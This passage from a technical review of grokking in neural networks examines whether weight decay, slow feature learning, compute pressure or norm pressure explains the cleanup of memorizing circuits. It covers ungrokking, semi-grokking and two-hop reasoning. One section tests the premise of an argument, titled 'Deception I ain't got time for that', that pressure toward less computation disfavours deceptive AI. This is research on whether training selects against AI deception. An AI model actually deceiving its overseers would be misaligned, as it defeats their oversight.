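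In 2025, Prieto and colleagues argued that such rounding errors keep many networks from grokking without regularization. When they replaced softmax with a version that avoids the errors, networks generalized late with no regularization. On this account, weight decay helps partly by keeping the logits small enough for learning to continue. Much of the gradient after memorization also points along the current weights, so it only scales up the logits. Manir and Rupa describe work in which removing this part of the gradient made networks generalize much faster.

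Rounding errors can also have the opposite effect. Nanda and colleagues caused slingshots in a one-layer transformer by calculating its loss at lower precision. Many gradients became zero, which widened the differences in scale that destabilize adaptive optimizers. The same kind of error might stall one network and cause another to generalize, so a single run without weight decay is weak evidence about its effect.

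### Slow feature learning

Another explanation attributes the delay to the time a network takes to learn useful features. In the early stage that Lyu and colleagues described, called "lazy", a network only combines fixed features, and in the later "rich" stage the features themselves change. In their account, weight decay ends the lazy stage by shrinking large starting weights. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2024 that training can end this stage without weight decay. They used plain gradient descent with no regularization to train a two-layer network to fit a polynomial, and it grokked. The delay depends on how quickly the network learns features and how well its starting features suit the task.

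Pracher and colleagues give decay a larger part in the same transition. In their theory, late feature learning depends on the small training error that decay leaves behind. The fraction of each component of the answers that remains as error is

Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where Λ measures how easily the current features can produce that component, and doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2^D. For D = 2 and λ = 0.01, the error is only 2% of a component with Λ = 1, but 50% of one with Λ = 0.02. If λ is zero, the error disappears and feature learning stops once the network has fitted the data.

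This conclusion depends on their use of squared loss, which can reach zero. Cross-entropy never does, so some error remains to drive feature learning even without weight decay. The conclusion also does not apply to a network that learns its features while it is still reducing the training loss, as in Kumar and colleagues' account. The two theories are therefore compatible. Weight decay creates the error that drives late learning in the first theory, whereas in Kumar and colleagues' theory the error is already present and the network responds to it slowly.

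### A model with a weak signal and strong noise

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, made this kind of delay exactly solvable. Each example in their task has a label y, either +1 or −1. The input contains a weak signal, x₁ = εy, where ε is now the strength of the signal, and d random numbers z that have nothing to do with the label. The model is

f(x) = uv·x₁ + z·w

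and training adjusts u, v and the list of noise weights w to bring f(x) close to y in squared error. The signal alone would be enough to classify every example, but the noise features also happen to correlate with the labels in any finite training set. The noise weights exploit these correlations, which amounts to memorization.

Let θ = εuv be the signal's contribution to the output, so that f(x) = θy + z·w. A perfect solution has θ = 1 and w = 0. The noise weights respond to errors quickly. The signal's contribution grows slowly, because ε is small and because each of u and v learns at a rate proportional to the other. With n training examples and γ = d/n noise features per example, the noise weights soon settle, and without decay the signal then follows

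rate of change of θ ≈ 2ε(1 − γ) × θ(1 − θ)

The factor 1 − γ appears because memorization has already removed most of the error from which the model could learn the signal. The size of the noise weights is about (1 − θ) × √(γ/(1 − γ)), and test accuracy depends on the ratio of θ to that size.

One of their experiments used 400 examples, 360 noise features and a signal strength of 0.01. If u and v are equal, the formulas then give the following values as training proceeds without decay.

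| Signal θ | Size of noise weights | Test accuracy | Total squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 51% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 63% | 102 |
| 0.83 | 0.51 | 95% | 166 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | nearly 100% | 190 |

Starting from θ = 0.1, the model needs about 3,800 steps at a learning rate of 0.5 to reach 95% test accuracy, long after it can correctly classify most training examples. The noise weights shrink toward zero although nothing penalizes their size. As the signal supplies more of the required output, the memorized part would make predictions overshoot their targets, so the gradient removes it. Meanwhile, the total squared norm rises sevenfold because a weak signal requires large u and v.

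Weight decay works against generalization here. It lowers the final value of θ from 1 to

1 − λ / (ε(1 − γ))

or to zero if this is negative. Test accuracy of 95% requires θ to reach about 0.83, so any decay above about 0.00017 rules it out. In Gning and Dohmatob's experiments, a decay of 0.001 did prevent the model from reaching 95%, but with a signal ten times stronger the same decay was harmless. Even a tolerable decay of 0.0001 makes the delay about a third longer, whereas more decay shortens it in modular addition. The difference comes from the norm that the rule requires. The Fourier circuit needs a smaller norm than memorizing enough pairs does, while a faint signal needs a larger norm than fitting noise does.

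The amount of data also matters. With 395 noise features instead of 360, θ must reach about 0.94 before test accuracy is 95%, so for a long stretch the model has largely learned the signal but leftover noise weights still spoil its predictions. If noise features outnumber examples, memorization can remove the training error completely. When it does, the model has no error left from which to learn the signal, and test accuracy ends at chance.

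The model proves that a network can generalize late and lose its memorization without weight decay, but two of its features limit how far this result applies to transformers. First, the model is given the useful signal and only has to amplify it, whereas a network learning modular addition has to build its waves. Second, the model uses squared loss, which penalizes outputs that are too large, and this is why the gradient removes the noise weights. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, so the gradient has no such overshoot to correct in a memorizing circuit that still raises the correct answer's logit on training examples.

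### Rising norms and late collapse

Golechha reported in 2024 that networks trained on more realistic tasks also grokked without weight decay, and that their parameter norms increased. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin used a similar set-up but trained for much longer. They trained a three-layer network without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times their usual size. Test accuracy rose sharply after about 100,000 steps and peaked near one million, while the norm kept growing. By ten million steps, test accuracy had fallen to about 50%, although training accuracy was still perfect.

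With a decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell only slightly and then stayed near its peak. Decay seems to have kept a few weights from becoming extreme. In the first layer of the network without decay, one weight reached about −14.8, far outside the range at peak accuracy, and some neurons' weights came to resemble individual digits. In another run that started with weights four times their usual size, the average norm was 17.5 before generalization, 16.8 during it and 27.6 during the collapse, so the large increase accompanied the loss of generalization. These digit experiments call for some caution because Chou and colleagues found that an unusual training set-up can create an artificial delay on this task.

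Prakash and Martin also saw a collapse in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, which they describe as a return to chance, although chance would be below 1%. They give the weight decay setting only for the digit networks, so it is unclear whether a lack of weight decay caused this second collapse.

The transformer relied on the same three key frequencies before and after the collapse, and the corresponding waves in its average logits became about seven times larger. The Fourier circuit had evidently survived. But the three frequencies' share of the embedding's strength dropped from 89% to 12%, not far above the 5% they would have if all frequencies were equally strong. Other contributions had grown back and were overriding the circuit on about a third of the test pairs.

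### Whether another pressure can take the place of decay

Varma and colleagues suggest that when grokking occurs without weight decay, other, implicit pressures in training can play the same role. One plausible candidate is gradient descent's tendency to favor large margins. Thilak and colleagues cite a proof of this by Soudry and colleagues for linear models trained on two classes that a straight boundary can separate. Without decay, the weights grow forever, but their proportions slowly approach those with the largest margin for a given norm. Circuit efficiency measures much the same thing, so the training loss alone can favor efficient solutions.

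This pressure acts extremely slowly, with the remaining gap to the largest margin shrinking in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. That could account for very long delays, but the theorem concerns a much simpler model and does not predict the cycles that Thilak and colleagues observed.

The reply that another pressure substitutes for weight decay fits every result if that pressure can be chosen after a network has generalized. It becomes testable once its proponents specify a quantity and predict the effect of changing it. If that quantity is the margin per unit of norm, the first step would be to train networks without decay that contain only a memorizing or only a generalizing circuit, and compare their efficiency. Varma and colleagues did this with decay. If an implicit pressure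 acts like decay, networks trained without decay should also have a critical dataset size below which further training undoes grokking, and it should be about the same as with decay.

Two of the results above limit the reply. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the generalizing solution has a much larger norm than the memorized one, so a preference for small weights cannot be the substitute for decay there. The digit network without decay lost its generalization while training on its original examples. A pressure equivalent to decay should have kept it near the solution it had found.

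### The delay, the circuit and the removal

Weight decay is not necessary for delayed generalization. Transformers trained on modular division, two-layer networks fitting polynomials, and Gning and Dohmatob's model all generalized late without it. A delay requires only a fast way to fit the training data and a slower way to learn the rule. When weight decay drives the slower process, as in the running example, its strength determines how long the delay lasts.

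The Fourier circuit does not strictly need decay either, since it formed in networks trained with dropout instead. He and colleagues added decay only when they held back part of the addition table, and their network learned waves from the full table without it. But with 30% of the table, the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues apparently formed a Fourier circuit only when it was regularized. Decay or a substitute seems to matter for the circuit when the training set is small enough to memorize easily. The division transformers that grokked without decay may have formed a similar circuit, but one cannot tell from their accuracy curves.

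The evidence is weakest for the removal of the memorizing circuit without weight decay. A network can generalize with some memorization left, so late generalization without decay does not prove that any of the circuit was removed. In Gning and Dohmatob's work, the noise weights vanish without decay, but through a mechanism that depends on squared loss. Nanda and colleagues' run without decay does not show whether removal needs decay, because that network never learned the rule. The digit networks suggest that decay also matters after generalization, because only the network with decay kept most of its test accuracy through ten million steps.

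## Cleanup as pressure toward less computation

The circuit efficiency explanation attributes cleanup to the size of the weights. Another interpretation is that training removes the memorizing circuit because it wastes computation. The argument in *Deception I ain't got time for that* depends on training having this kind of pressure toward less computation.

Cleanup does not literally reduce the amount of computation the network performs. The transformer in the running example needs about 280,000 multiplications to answer one sum, both before and after cleanup, because multiplying by a weight close to zero takes as long as multiplying by a large one. Neither the training loss nor weight decay contains a term for running time, so nothing in training rewards a faster computation. An engineer could reduce the computation by deleting unused neurons after training, but that later saving could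 not have guided training.

### Four meanings of "less computation"

A network that always performs the same arithmetic can still use it in different ways, so "less computation" could mean several things: predictions that depend on fewer active neurons, fewer sequential steps, a smaller circuit with fewer parts or stored facts, or a shorter description in bits.

These meanings can conflict. Compare the Fourier circuit with an idealized lookup table that has one neuron for each of the 3,830 training sums.

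| | Lookup table | Fourier circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 1 for each sum, 3,830 in all | Most of the network's 512 |
| Sequential steps | Recognize the pair, give the answer | Form waves, multiply them, compare with each answer |
| Size | 3,830 separate entries | A few waves that serve every sum |
| Description | About 26,000 bits for the answers alone | A short formula and five frequencies |

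The table has more parts and a longer description, but it takes fewer steps. It is only an illustration, because 3,830 neurons would not fit in the running example, so the memorizing circuit there has to spread its answers over shared neurons.

### Active neurons in sparse parity

The best evidence for a pressure toward fewer active neurons comes from Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla's *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023). They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them. From 1,000 training examples, the network had to learn which three numbers mattered.

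To count the active neurons, Merrill and colleagues ranked all neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed the weakest ones. They recorded the smallest number of neurons that could still reproduce every prediction of the full network. This number fell by orders of magnitude at the same time as the test loss fell. In five runs, the final networks relied on 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 of their 1,000 neurons.

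The neurons of the final group were inactive during memorization and began to grow rapidly just before the network generalized. Neurons that were active during memorization grew slightly and then shrank away, so the final group was not a trimmed version of the memorizing network. Merrill and colleagues saw the same pattern with a tenth of the weight decay, and with products of four numbers instead of three.

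However, the final networks were larger than they needed to be. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of three inputs its own neuron, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six. A four-neuron solution also exists, but training never found it.

The parameter norm may explain why. In the eight-neuron solution, the neuron for the combination (s₁, s₂, s₃) can compute

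ReLU(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ − 1)

which is 2 for its own combination and 0 for all others. The output layer multiplies this by ½ or −½. A four-neuron solution needs only the sum of the three inputs, X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃:

1.5 × ReLU(X − 1) − 0.5 × ReLU(X + 1) + 0.5 × ReLU(1 − X) − 1.5 × ReLU(−X − 1)

For X = 3, 1, −1 and −3, this gives the correct products, 1, −1, 1 and −1. If we rescale each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to minimize the norm without changing the output, both solutions have a squared parameter norm of exactly 16. Weight decay therefore doesn't favor four neurons over eight, but a penalty on each active neuron would.

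Unlike an ℓ1 penalty, weight decay does not penalize spreading a ReLU neuron's computation over many neurons. Suppose we replace one neuron with n copies and divide all their incoming and outgoing weights by √n. The output and the sum of squared weights stay the same, but the sum of absolute weights becomes √n times larger. Merrill and colleagues attribute the falling number of active neurons to the penalty on the norm, which dominates once the training loss is close to zero. On that explanation, the dense memorizing network disappears because it needs larger weights overall, and the small number of remaining neurons is a side effect.

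### Extra work in modular addition

Cleanup doesn't seem to minimize the number of active neurons. If it did, the Fourier circuit should also end up in a small part of the network, but most of the neurons in the running example follow one of the key frequencies, including 44 that follow frequency 14. Nanda and colleagues' networks also failed to grok with an ℓ1 penalty, but this is only weak evidence because the penalty may have been far too strong.

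The finished network also does unnecessary computation. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the neurons' activity that were waves in a + b at the key frequencies, the test loss fell by 77%. The rest of the activity was slightly harmful, but cleanup had not removed it.

The two attention heads that amplify the embedding are a clearer example. They divide their attention between the two numbers in almost exactly opposite ways but produce nearly the same output from each number. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses these heads to compensate. If so, the network uses half its attention heads to keep its weights small.

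Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so it can favor more sequential steps, whereas a penalty on the number of steps would favor a single step. Suppose a signal has to become 16 times larger. A single weight of 16 has a square of 256. Two weights of 4, applied one after the other, have squares that add up to 32, and the squares of four weights of 2 add up to 16.

### The lookup-table objection

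A preference for speed might protect the memorizing circuit. Looking up a stored answer takes one step, while applying a rule usually takes several. If training penalized each sequential step, we would expect it to remove the rule rather than the lookup table.

The strength of this objection depends on the machine. An ordinary computer can fetch one entry from memory without reading the others. A standard neural network evaluates every neuron on every input, so a table with one neuron per example takes more total work as the number of examples grows, even though the number of steps stays the same. The objection is therefore strong if "less computation" means fewer steps, but weak if it means less total work.

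Real memorizing circuits, too, do more than look up stored examples. Merrill and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and, like He and colleagues, found that before grokking, the memorizing networks already got b + a right when a + b was in the training set. This shortcut fails for division because order matters, and there test accuracy before grokking was near zero.

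The running example cannot show whether cleanup favors fewer steps, because its network has only one layer, so memorized and computed answers pass through the same attention heads and neurons. A deeper network can produce an answer in an early layer or build it up over several layers.

### Two-hop reasoning

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied questions that require two facts. For example, given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, a network should say when Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the "bridge entity" that links the two facts, and each lookup is a "hop". The network had to answer without first writing down the bridge entity.

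Researchers trained eight-layer transformers on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities and a sample of the conclusions that follow from pairs of those facts. In one run, the training set had 7.2 conclusions for every fact available for combination. By about step 14,000, the network had fitted more than 99% of its training data but had never got more than 9.2% of unseen conclusions right. It took around 50 times as many steps to approach perfect accuracy on them.

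#### Where each hop takes place

Wang, Yue and colleagues used two methods to locate the hops. The logit lens treats a state in the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer, which shows what answer that state would give. Causal tracing replaces one state with the corresponding state from a different question and tests whether the final answer changes.

After grokking, the layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and store the bridge entity. Layers 5 to 8 combine that entity with the second half of the question and look up the second fact.

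Before grokking, the logit lens could already find the bridge entity at layer 5, but replacing that state had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew substantially during grokking. Wang, Yue and colleagues conclude that the upper layers learned the second hop only during grokking, and that the network had previously mapped most questions directly to memorized conclusions.

If so, grokking replaced a direct answer with two lookups in sequence, whereas a pressure toward fewer steps would have done the opposite. However, the direct route is inferred from the missing second lookup, since no one identified the memorizing circuit itself.

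#### Counting stored facts

The number of stored items, by contrast, falls. A network that memorizes everything has to store all 40,000 facts and, in the run above, 273,600 conclusions, or about 314,000 items. The two-hop circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, or at most 80,000 items.

With 18 conclusions per fact, memorization would require about 724,000 items, while the limit for the two-hop circuit stays at 80,000. In that run, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen conclusions before it finished fitting its training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed increases both totals together, and did not change how far generalization lagged behind memorization.

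Wang, Yue and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, because the ratio of conclusions to facts matters more than the amount of data. It still fits the reasoning behind circuit efficiency, because adding entities gives both circuits more to store, whereas adding sums in modular addition gives only the memorizing circuit more to store. Stronger weight decay also sped up grokking, as circuit efficiency predicts. However, the number of stored facts is only a stand-in for the parameter norm that each circuit needs.

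The two-hop results are thus evidence for a pressure toward smaller circuits and against a pressure toward fewer steps. But the final circuit is still larger than it has to be. It stores many facts twice, because the upper layers cannot use the weights in the lower ones and need their own copy of every fact they look up.

This also explains why the network could not combine some facts, even after two million steps. Wang, Yue and colleagues had set aside 5% of the facts, which the network learned individually but never saw in a two-hop conclusion, so training did not push the upper layers to store them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of two-hop generalization, also traces failures on the second hop to a mismatch between layers. When Wang, Yue and colleagues instead had the network compare two entities, such as by age, it looked up both facts at the same time in its lower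 layers. It needed only one copy of each fact, and it also succeeded with facts that it had never compared in training.

#### Networks that reuse their layers

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained a "looped" transformer that sends each question through the same four layers several times, so every pass can use the same stored facts. With two passes, the network learned to combine facts that it had never combined in training. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which performs the same amount of computation, never learned to do this.

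Networks succeeded on these questions only when they reused weights, and more computation also made learning faster. A network with four passes reached its final accuracy after about 2,000 epochs, compared with 7,000 for two passes. It also took fewer hours, although each answer required twice as much computation.

Kohli and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the memorization stage. The looped network answered training questions correctly even though the bridge entity was not reliably readable, which supports the idea that the network had memorized the conclusions directly. The bridge entity became readable later, when the network began to generalize.

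A strong penalty on sequential steps could make such a rule impossible to learn. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that some multi-hop tasks require a minimum number of layers. A network with fewer layers has too few sequential steps to complete the chain.

### Compressed size during grokking

Evidence that grokking makes networks simpler does not show that it makes them compute less, because a program with a short description can still take a long time to run. For example, a program that prints the digit 1 a billion times fits on one line.

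DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, estimated the length of a network's shortest description by compressing its weights. They trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Ordinary file compression reveals little, because the weights contain mostly random detail left over from their starting values and from training. The team therefore first rounded each network's weights and reduced the number of independent directions in its weight matrices, as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed tolerance. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods.

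The networks' compressed size rose while they memorized and fell as they generalized. It usually stayed high in networks trained without regularization, which never generalized. The evidence from modular arithmetic supports a shorter description more directly than the other three meanings of less computation.

The measurements are rough, though. The main results allow the loss to change by 1, and a loss of 1 means the right answer has a probability of only 37%, but the same rise and fall appeared with other tolerances. The files also remained too large to guarantee good test performance. For addition, the training set had about 2,550 examples, and DeMoss and colleagues' formula gives a meaningful guarantee only below about 5,100 bits. None of their networks met the equivalent limit. Because compression gives only an upper bound on complexity, the method is better at showing changes in complexity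 than at measuring its true value.

#### Small weights can still hold detail

Weight decay affects the length of the description only indirectly. If a weight can lie anywhere within a certain range and its value matters down to a certain precision, storing it takes about

log₂(range / precision)

bits. Halving the range saves just one bit. A network can therefore have small weights and still store a lot of information in their fine detail, and DeMoss and colleagues report that this happens in practice.

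One regularization method adds random noise to the weights during training, so that the network cannot rely on very small differences in their values. It also penalizes weight matrices with many independent directions and keeps the usual weight decay. Networks trained this way grokked, and they were more compressible than networks trained with weight decay alone.

DeMoss and colleagues conclude that the fall in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking and that a small norm is only one way for a network to be simple. Their results show that complexity and norm can vary separately, but not that pressure toward short descriptions causes cleanup. In the networks trained with weight decay alone, nothing in training penalized description length, so its fall must have had another cause, and pressure on the norm is the obvious candidate.

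### The local learning coefficient

Another measure of simplicity asks how much a network's weights could change without making its loss worse. Suppose we pick weights at random in the neighborhood of a solution. For small ε, the share of them whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to

ε^c

where c is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is x², with a single weight x, then c = ½. If it is x² + y², both weights matter and c = 1. If the network has a second weight y that does not affect the loss at all, c stays at ½. So the coefficient is roughly half the number of independent directions in which a change to the weights matters. It does not depend on how large the weights are or how long the network takes to run.

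The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. For n training examples, the theory gives each group of similar solutions a score of about

n × (average loss) + c × log n

and considers lower scores more probable. With 3,830 examples, lowering c by 10 makes up for an increase of about 0.02 in the average loss. Once a network has memorized its training set, its loss is far smaller than that, so differences in c could decide which solution is more probable. Gradient descent does not sample solutions according to these probabilities, however, so the theory indicates which solution is simpler but not when, or whether, training will reach it.

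Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured the coefficient in two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. They trained these networks on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starts, using very weak weight decay. The coefficient, which they computed only from training data, rose to a peak after memorization and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums rose. It kept falling for some time after accuracy had levelled off.

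Their formulas do not predict this fall. For a network with 1,024 neurons, they give a coefficient of between 2,800 and 27,000 for the memorizing solution and about 81,000 for the generalizing one, which would be a rise. The two values are not really comparable, because the first assumes that the input weights are frozen and the second lets all the weights vary. The evidence for a move to a simpler solution therefore comes from the measurements.

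Other measurements in the same work suggest that cleanup does not leave a minimal circuit. The final coefficient grew in proportion to the number of neurons, even though networks of every width generalized. If wide networks kept only the neurons they needed, extra neurons would not raise the coefficient, just as the unused weight y did not. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant neurons attached. So in modular addition, the general solution can be simpler than the memorized one and still use nearly every neuron, as it does in the running example.

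### Separating a norm penalty from a compute penalty

None of these experiments penalized a network for its running time. An experiment that did would need a network whose running time can vary, such as a looped transformer, and a task where penalizing weights and penalizing computation would favor different circuits, such as answering two-hop questions.

Kohli and colleagues already let their networks stop early when answering test questions. The network halts when its prediction has stopped changing and is also confident, which leads it to use more passes for questions with more hops. During training, though, the researchers set the number of passes themselves. An experimenter could instead train the network to decide when to stop, using this loss:

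cross-entropy + price × (average number of passes) + (λ/2) × (parameter norm)²

Each pass would have to be shallow enough to allow only one lookup, so that a memorized conclusion would take one pass and a two-hop answer would take two. The experimenter could then vary the penalty per pass and the weight decay λ independently. The training set would need many conclusions per fact, so that the two-hop circuit has to store much less than the memorizing circuit.

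Once both circuits fit the training data, their cross-entropy losses are almost equal, so even a small penalty on computation steps would favor the memorized answers. If cleanup results from pressure to reduce the weight norm, raising λ should speed up the removal of memorized answers, and raising the step penalty should slow or prevent it. If cleanup results from pressure toward fewer steps, the step penalty alone should cause it, even with λ set to zero. These changes are best tested in copies of a network that already contains both circuits. Otherwise, a penalty that kept the two-hop circuit from forming could be mistaken for one that protected the memorizing circuit.

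A penalty on active neurons needs a different test, because solutions with fewer active neurons often also have a smaller norm. Sparse parity is suitable because its solutions with four and eight neurons can have the same norm. An experimenter could start with a network that has converged to eight neurons and add a small penalty for each active one. The penalty should push the network toward four neurons, whereas changing the weight decay should have no systematic effect on the number.

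## Cleanup as pressure toward better generalization

Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, but the memorizing circuit's errors on unseen inputs cannot be what causes training to remove it, because training never uses the test set. Suppose an experimenter changed the answers to all 8,940 or so test pairs in the running example. With the same starting weights, every training step would be identical, and the network would end up with the same Fourier circuit, which would now be wrong on the whole test set.

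Once there are enough training examples, solutions that generalize tend to need a smaller parameter norm than memorization does, so weight decay favors them without any information about the test set. This is a weaker claim than saying that training removes circuits because they are wrong on unseen inputs. The two claims can be tested by taking a network that already generalizes perfectly and continuing to train it on far fewer examples. If training removes circuits only for being wrong on unseen inputs, the network should not change. If only the norm matters, memorization should return once the training set is small enough for it to need the smaller norm.

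The weight norm also explains why some networks appear to favor generalization over training accuracy. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) trained networks on modular addition with some of the answers wrong. Without regularization, the networks memorized the wrong answers and still got nearly all test pairs right. With regularization, they often gave the true sum even for the mislabeled training pairs. If 20% of the labels were wrong, for example, training accuracy would level off near 80% while test accuracy reached 100%. Each wrong label is an exception to the rule, and storing an exception takes extra weight. If the penalty on that weight exceeds the reduction in loss from storing the exception, training removes the exception, whether or not this helps on the test set.

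### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues tested the weaker claim by taking data away from networks that had already generalized. They trained the one-layer transformer from the running example on the full addition table until it got every pair right, then continued training on a small part of the table. One set of runs used seven subset sizes, each about 25% larger than the last, from 390 pairs (3% of the table) to 1,494 (12%), with ten random starts at each size.

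All 70 runs began with perfect test accuracy, and the networks kept getting their remaining training pairs right. Test accuracy fell to a low level with the smallest training sets and settled at a middling level with intermediate ones. Varma and colleagues call this reversal "ungrokking".

The literal generalization reading cannot explain this. The Fourier circuit was right on every pair, so it had no errors to correct. Training on the reduced set nevertheless replaced much of its contribution with memorization, which was wrong on most of the removed pairs. Ungrokking is also hard to explain if grokking is due only to slow feature learning, because these networks had already learned the features.

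Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a range of weight-decay strengths. Final test accuracy dropped sharply, from high to near zero, at about the same training set size each time, and the curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. This matched their prediction that the strength of decay would not change the threshold. If decay were just weakening a circuit that the smaller training set could no longer maintain, stronger decay should have weakened it more.

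Networks also ungrokked on other tasks, including other modular arithmetic operations and permutation composition. After 100,000 further steps on a reduced training set, test accuracy was often close to zero. For most of these tasks, the threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The fixed number of steps may explain some of the exceptions, since networks with weak decay change more slowly.

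One limitation is that the "unseen" pairs had been part of the original training set, so ungrokking is also a kind of forgetting. Varma and colleagues treat it as a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability when it trains on different data. That data usually contains new examples, but here the experimenters only removed old ones.

Networks can also lose generalization without any change in the training set, as the digit networks trained without weight decay did after millions of steps. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* distinguishes that collapse from ungrokking, which depends on decay. It also describes a warning sign in the weights. Randomly shuffling the entries of a weight matrix should destroy its structure, but in the collapsed networks some directions still stood out far more than chance would explain. No such directions appeared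 before the collapse. Afterward, the first layer had an average of 7.5 without decay and 2 with decay. The collapse therefore looks more like damage from abnormal weights than like a more efficient circuit replacing a less efficient one.

### Semi-grokking

The two circuits are about equally efficient near the critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues reasoned that training might then either select one or keep a mixture. A mixture would produce what they call semi-grokking, a late rise in test accuracy that stops well short of 100%.

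Semi-grokking is hard to observe because networks take extremely long to generalize on so little data and the circuits' efficiency varies between random initializations. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the threshold. They relied on chance to produce some networks with evenly matched circuits. At least six runs clearly ended at a middling accuracy, including one that finished at 83% after several temporary spikes.

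Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more training, so the mixtures may not have been permanent.

The run with 1,532 training pairs stayed near 55% accuracy on unseen pairs for ten million epochs, and its errors on those pairs had no influence on its training. When it generalized, its parameter norm dropped suddenly. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent had found a more efficient generalizing circuit. The timing fits this explanation, but one run cannot establish the cause, and they have no explanation for a later rise in its test loss.

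Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, also observed semi-grokking on addition modulo 113. They varied the width of a one-layer transformer, meaning the number of values it uses to represent each symbol. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 training pairs for near-perfect test accuracy, and one of width 32 needed about 4,000. Varma and colleagues used a width of 128 and found a lower threshold, which fits the trend. Huang and colleagues' curves average 11 random starts, so intermediate test accuracy could also come from a mix of networks that had generalized fully and networks that had not. They also use "ungrokking" for networks that memorize from a fresh start and never generalize, which differs from the reversal.

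They found that errors do push a network toward the rule in one situation, when the network is too small to memorize its training set. A network of width 8 could not memorize 3,000 training pairs. In some runs it first memorized part of the set, with no success on unseen pairs, and later improved on both the training and the test set. Its parameter norm tended to rise during this improvement, whereas in grokking the norm tended to fall. The pressure came from training examples that the network still got wrong and that the rule could correct. This pressure is absent once a network has memorized the whole training set, because no such errors remain.

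### Why the threshold depends on the starting point

A network that starts with a complete Fourier circuit can keep a given test accuracy with fewer than half the training pairs that a randomly initialized network needs to reach it. This suggests that the final network depends on the starting weights as well as on which circuit is more efficient.

Part of the difference may come from the circuits the networks learn. Training on the full table strongly favors an efficient Fourier circuit, and the network still has that circuit when the training set shrinks. A network trained from scratch on 1,000 pairs may learn only a less efficient version, or none. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) offers a related theory in which the number of training examples determines whether learned features remain stable. Under this theory, a feature could persist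 on a dataset from which a new network would be unlikely to learn it.

The other possibility is that networks get stuck. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied this in networks whose layers only multiply by weights, with no ReLU. In a network with three such layers, a feature of strength s needs a weight of s^(1/3) in each layer. If the data call for a strength of t and β is the strength of regularization, training minimizes

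½(s − t)² + (3β/2) × s^(2/3)

The second term rises infinitely steeply at s = 0, so a network without the feature is always at a local minimum. For t = 0.8, a second minimum with the feature present exists when β is below about 0.35, but it has the lower total only when β is below about 0.29. Whether a network has the feature can therefore depend on its past, which physicists call hysteresis. At β = 0.2, a network without the feature can stay that way although learning it would lower the total, and at β = 0.32, a network with the feature can keep it although losing it would lower the total.

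Ersoy and Wiesner trained such networks on data with two features. A network started from random weights learned both within about ten epochs. When they started it at the minimum with only one feature, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other, and when they started it with neither, it took more than 10,000. The noise from computing each gradient on a small random batch of examples eventually carried the weights over the barrier.

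If a similar barrier separates memorization from the Fourier circuit, a new network that memorizes first could keep memorizing even at training set sizes where the Fourier circuit is more efficient. A network that starts with the Fourier circuit could likewise keep it at sizes somewhat below the true threshold. But the analogy is limited because these linear networks cannot memorize their training examples, and because Varma and colleagues trained on the full set at every step, so their networks had no batch noise to help them escape. They also found that the mixture of circuits changed smoothly with training set size, which is evidence against a high barrier.

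In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used statistical tests from physics to check whether grokking is a true phase transition, treating the modulus as the size of the system. Their results strongly disfavor a smooth crossover but do not determine the type of transition. Barriers and hysteresis are typical of first-order transitions, such as freezing, so an explanation based on them remains open.

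The timing of weight decay matters too. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) describes transformers trained for 20,000 steps with decay switched on for only 5,000 of them. Decay was four times stronger in that window than in runs with constant decay, so the total amount was the same. Accuracy on inputs unlike the training examples was 15% with decay during the first 5,000 steps, the same as with no decay, and 74% with decay during the last 5,000. Windows that began between steps 2,500 and 12,500 did about as well as constant decay, which gave 91%.

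The training data and the strength of weight decay therefore do not fully determine which circuits a network ends up with. A circuit that formed under one set of conditions can persist under conditions that would not have produced it.

### The fading of in-context learning

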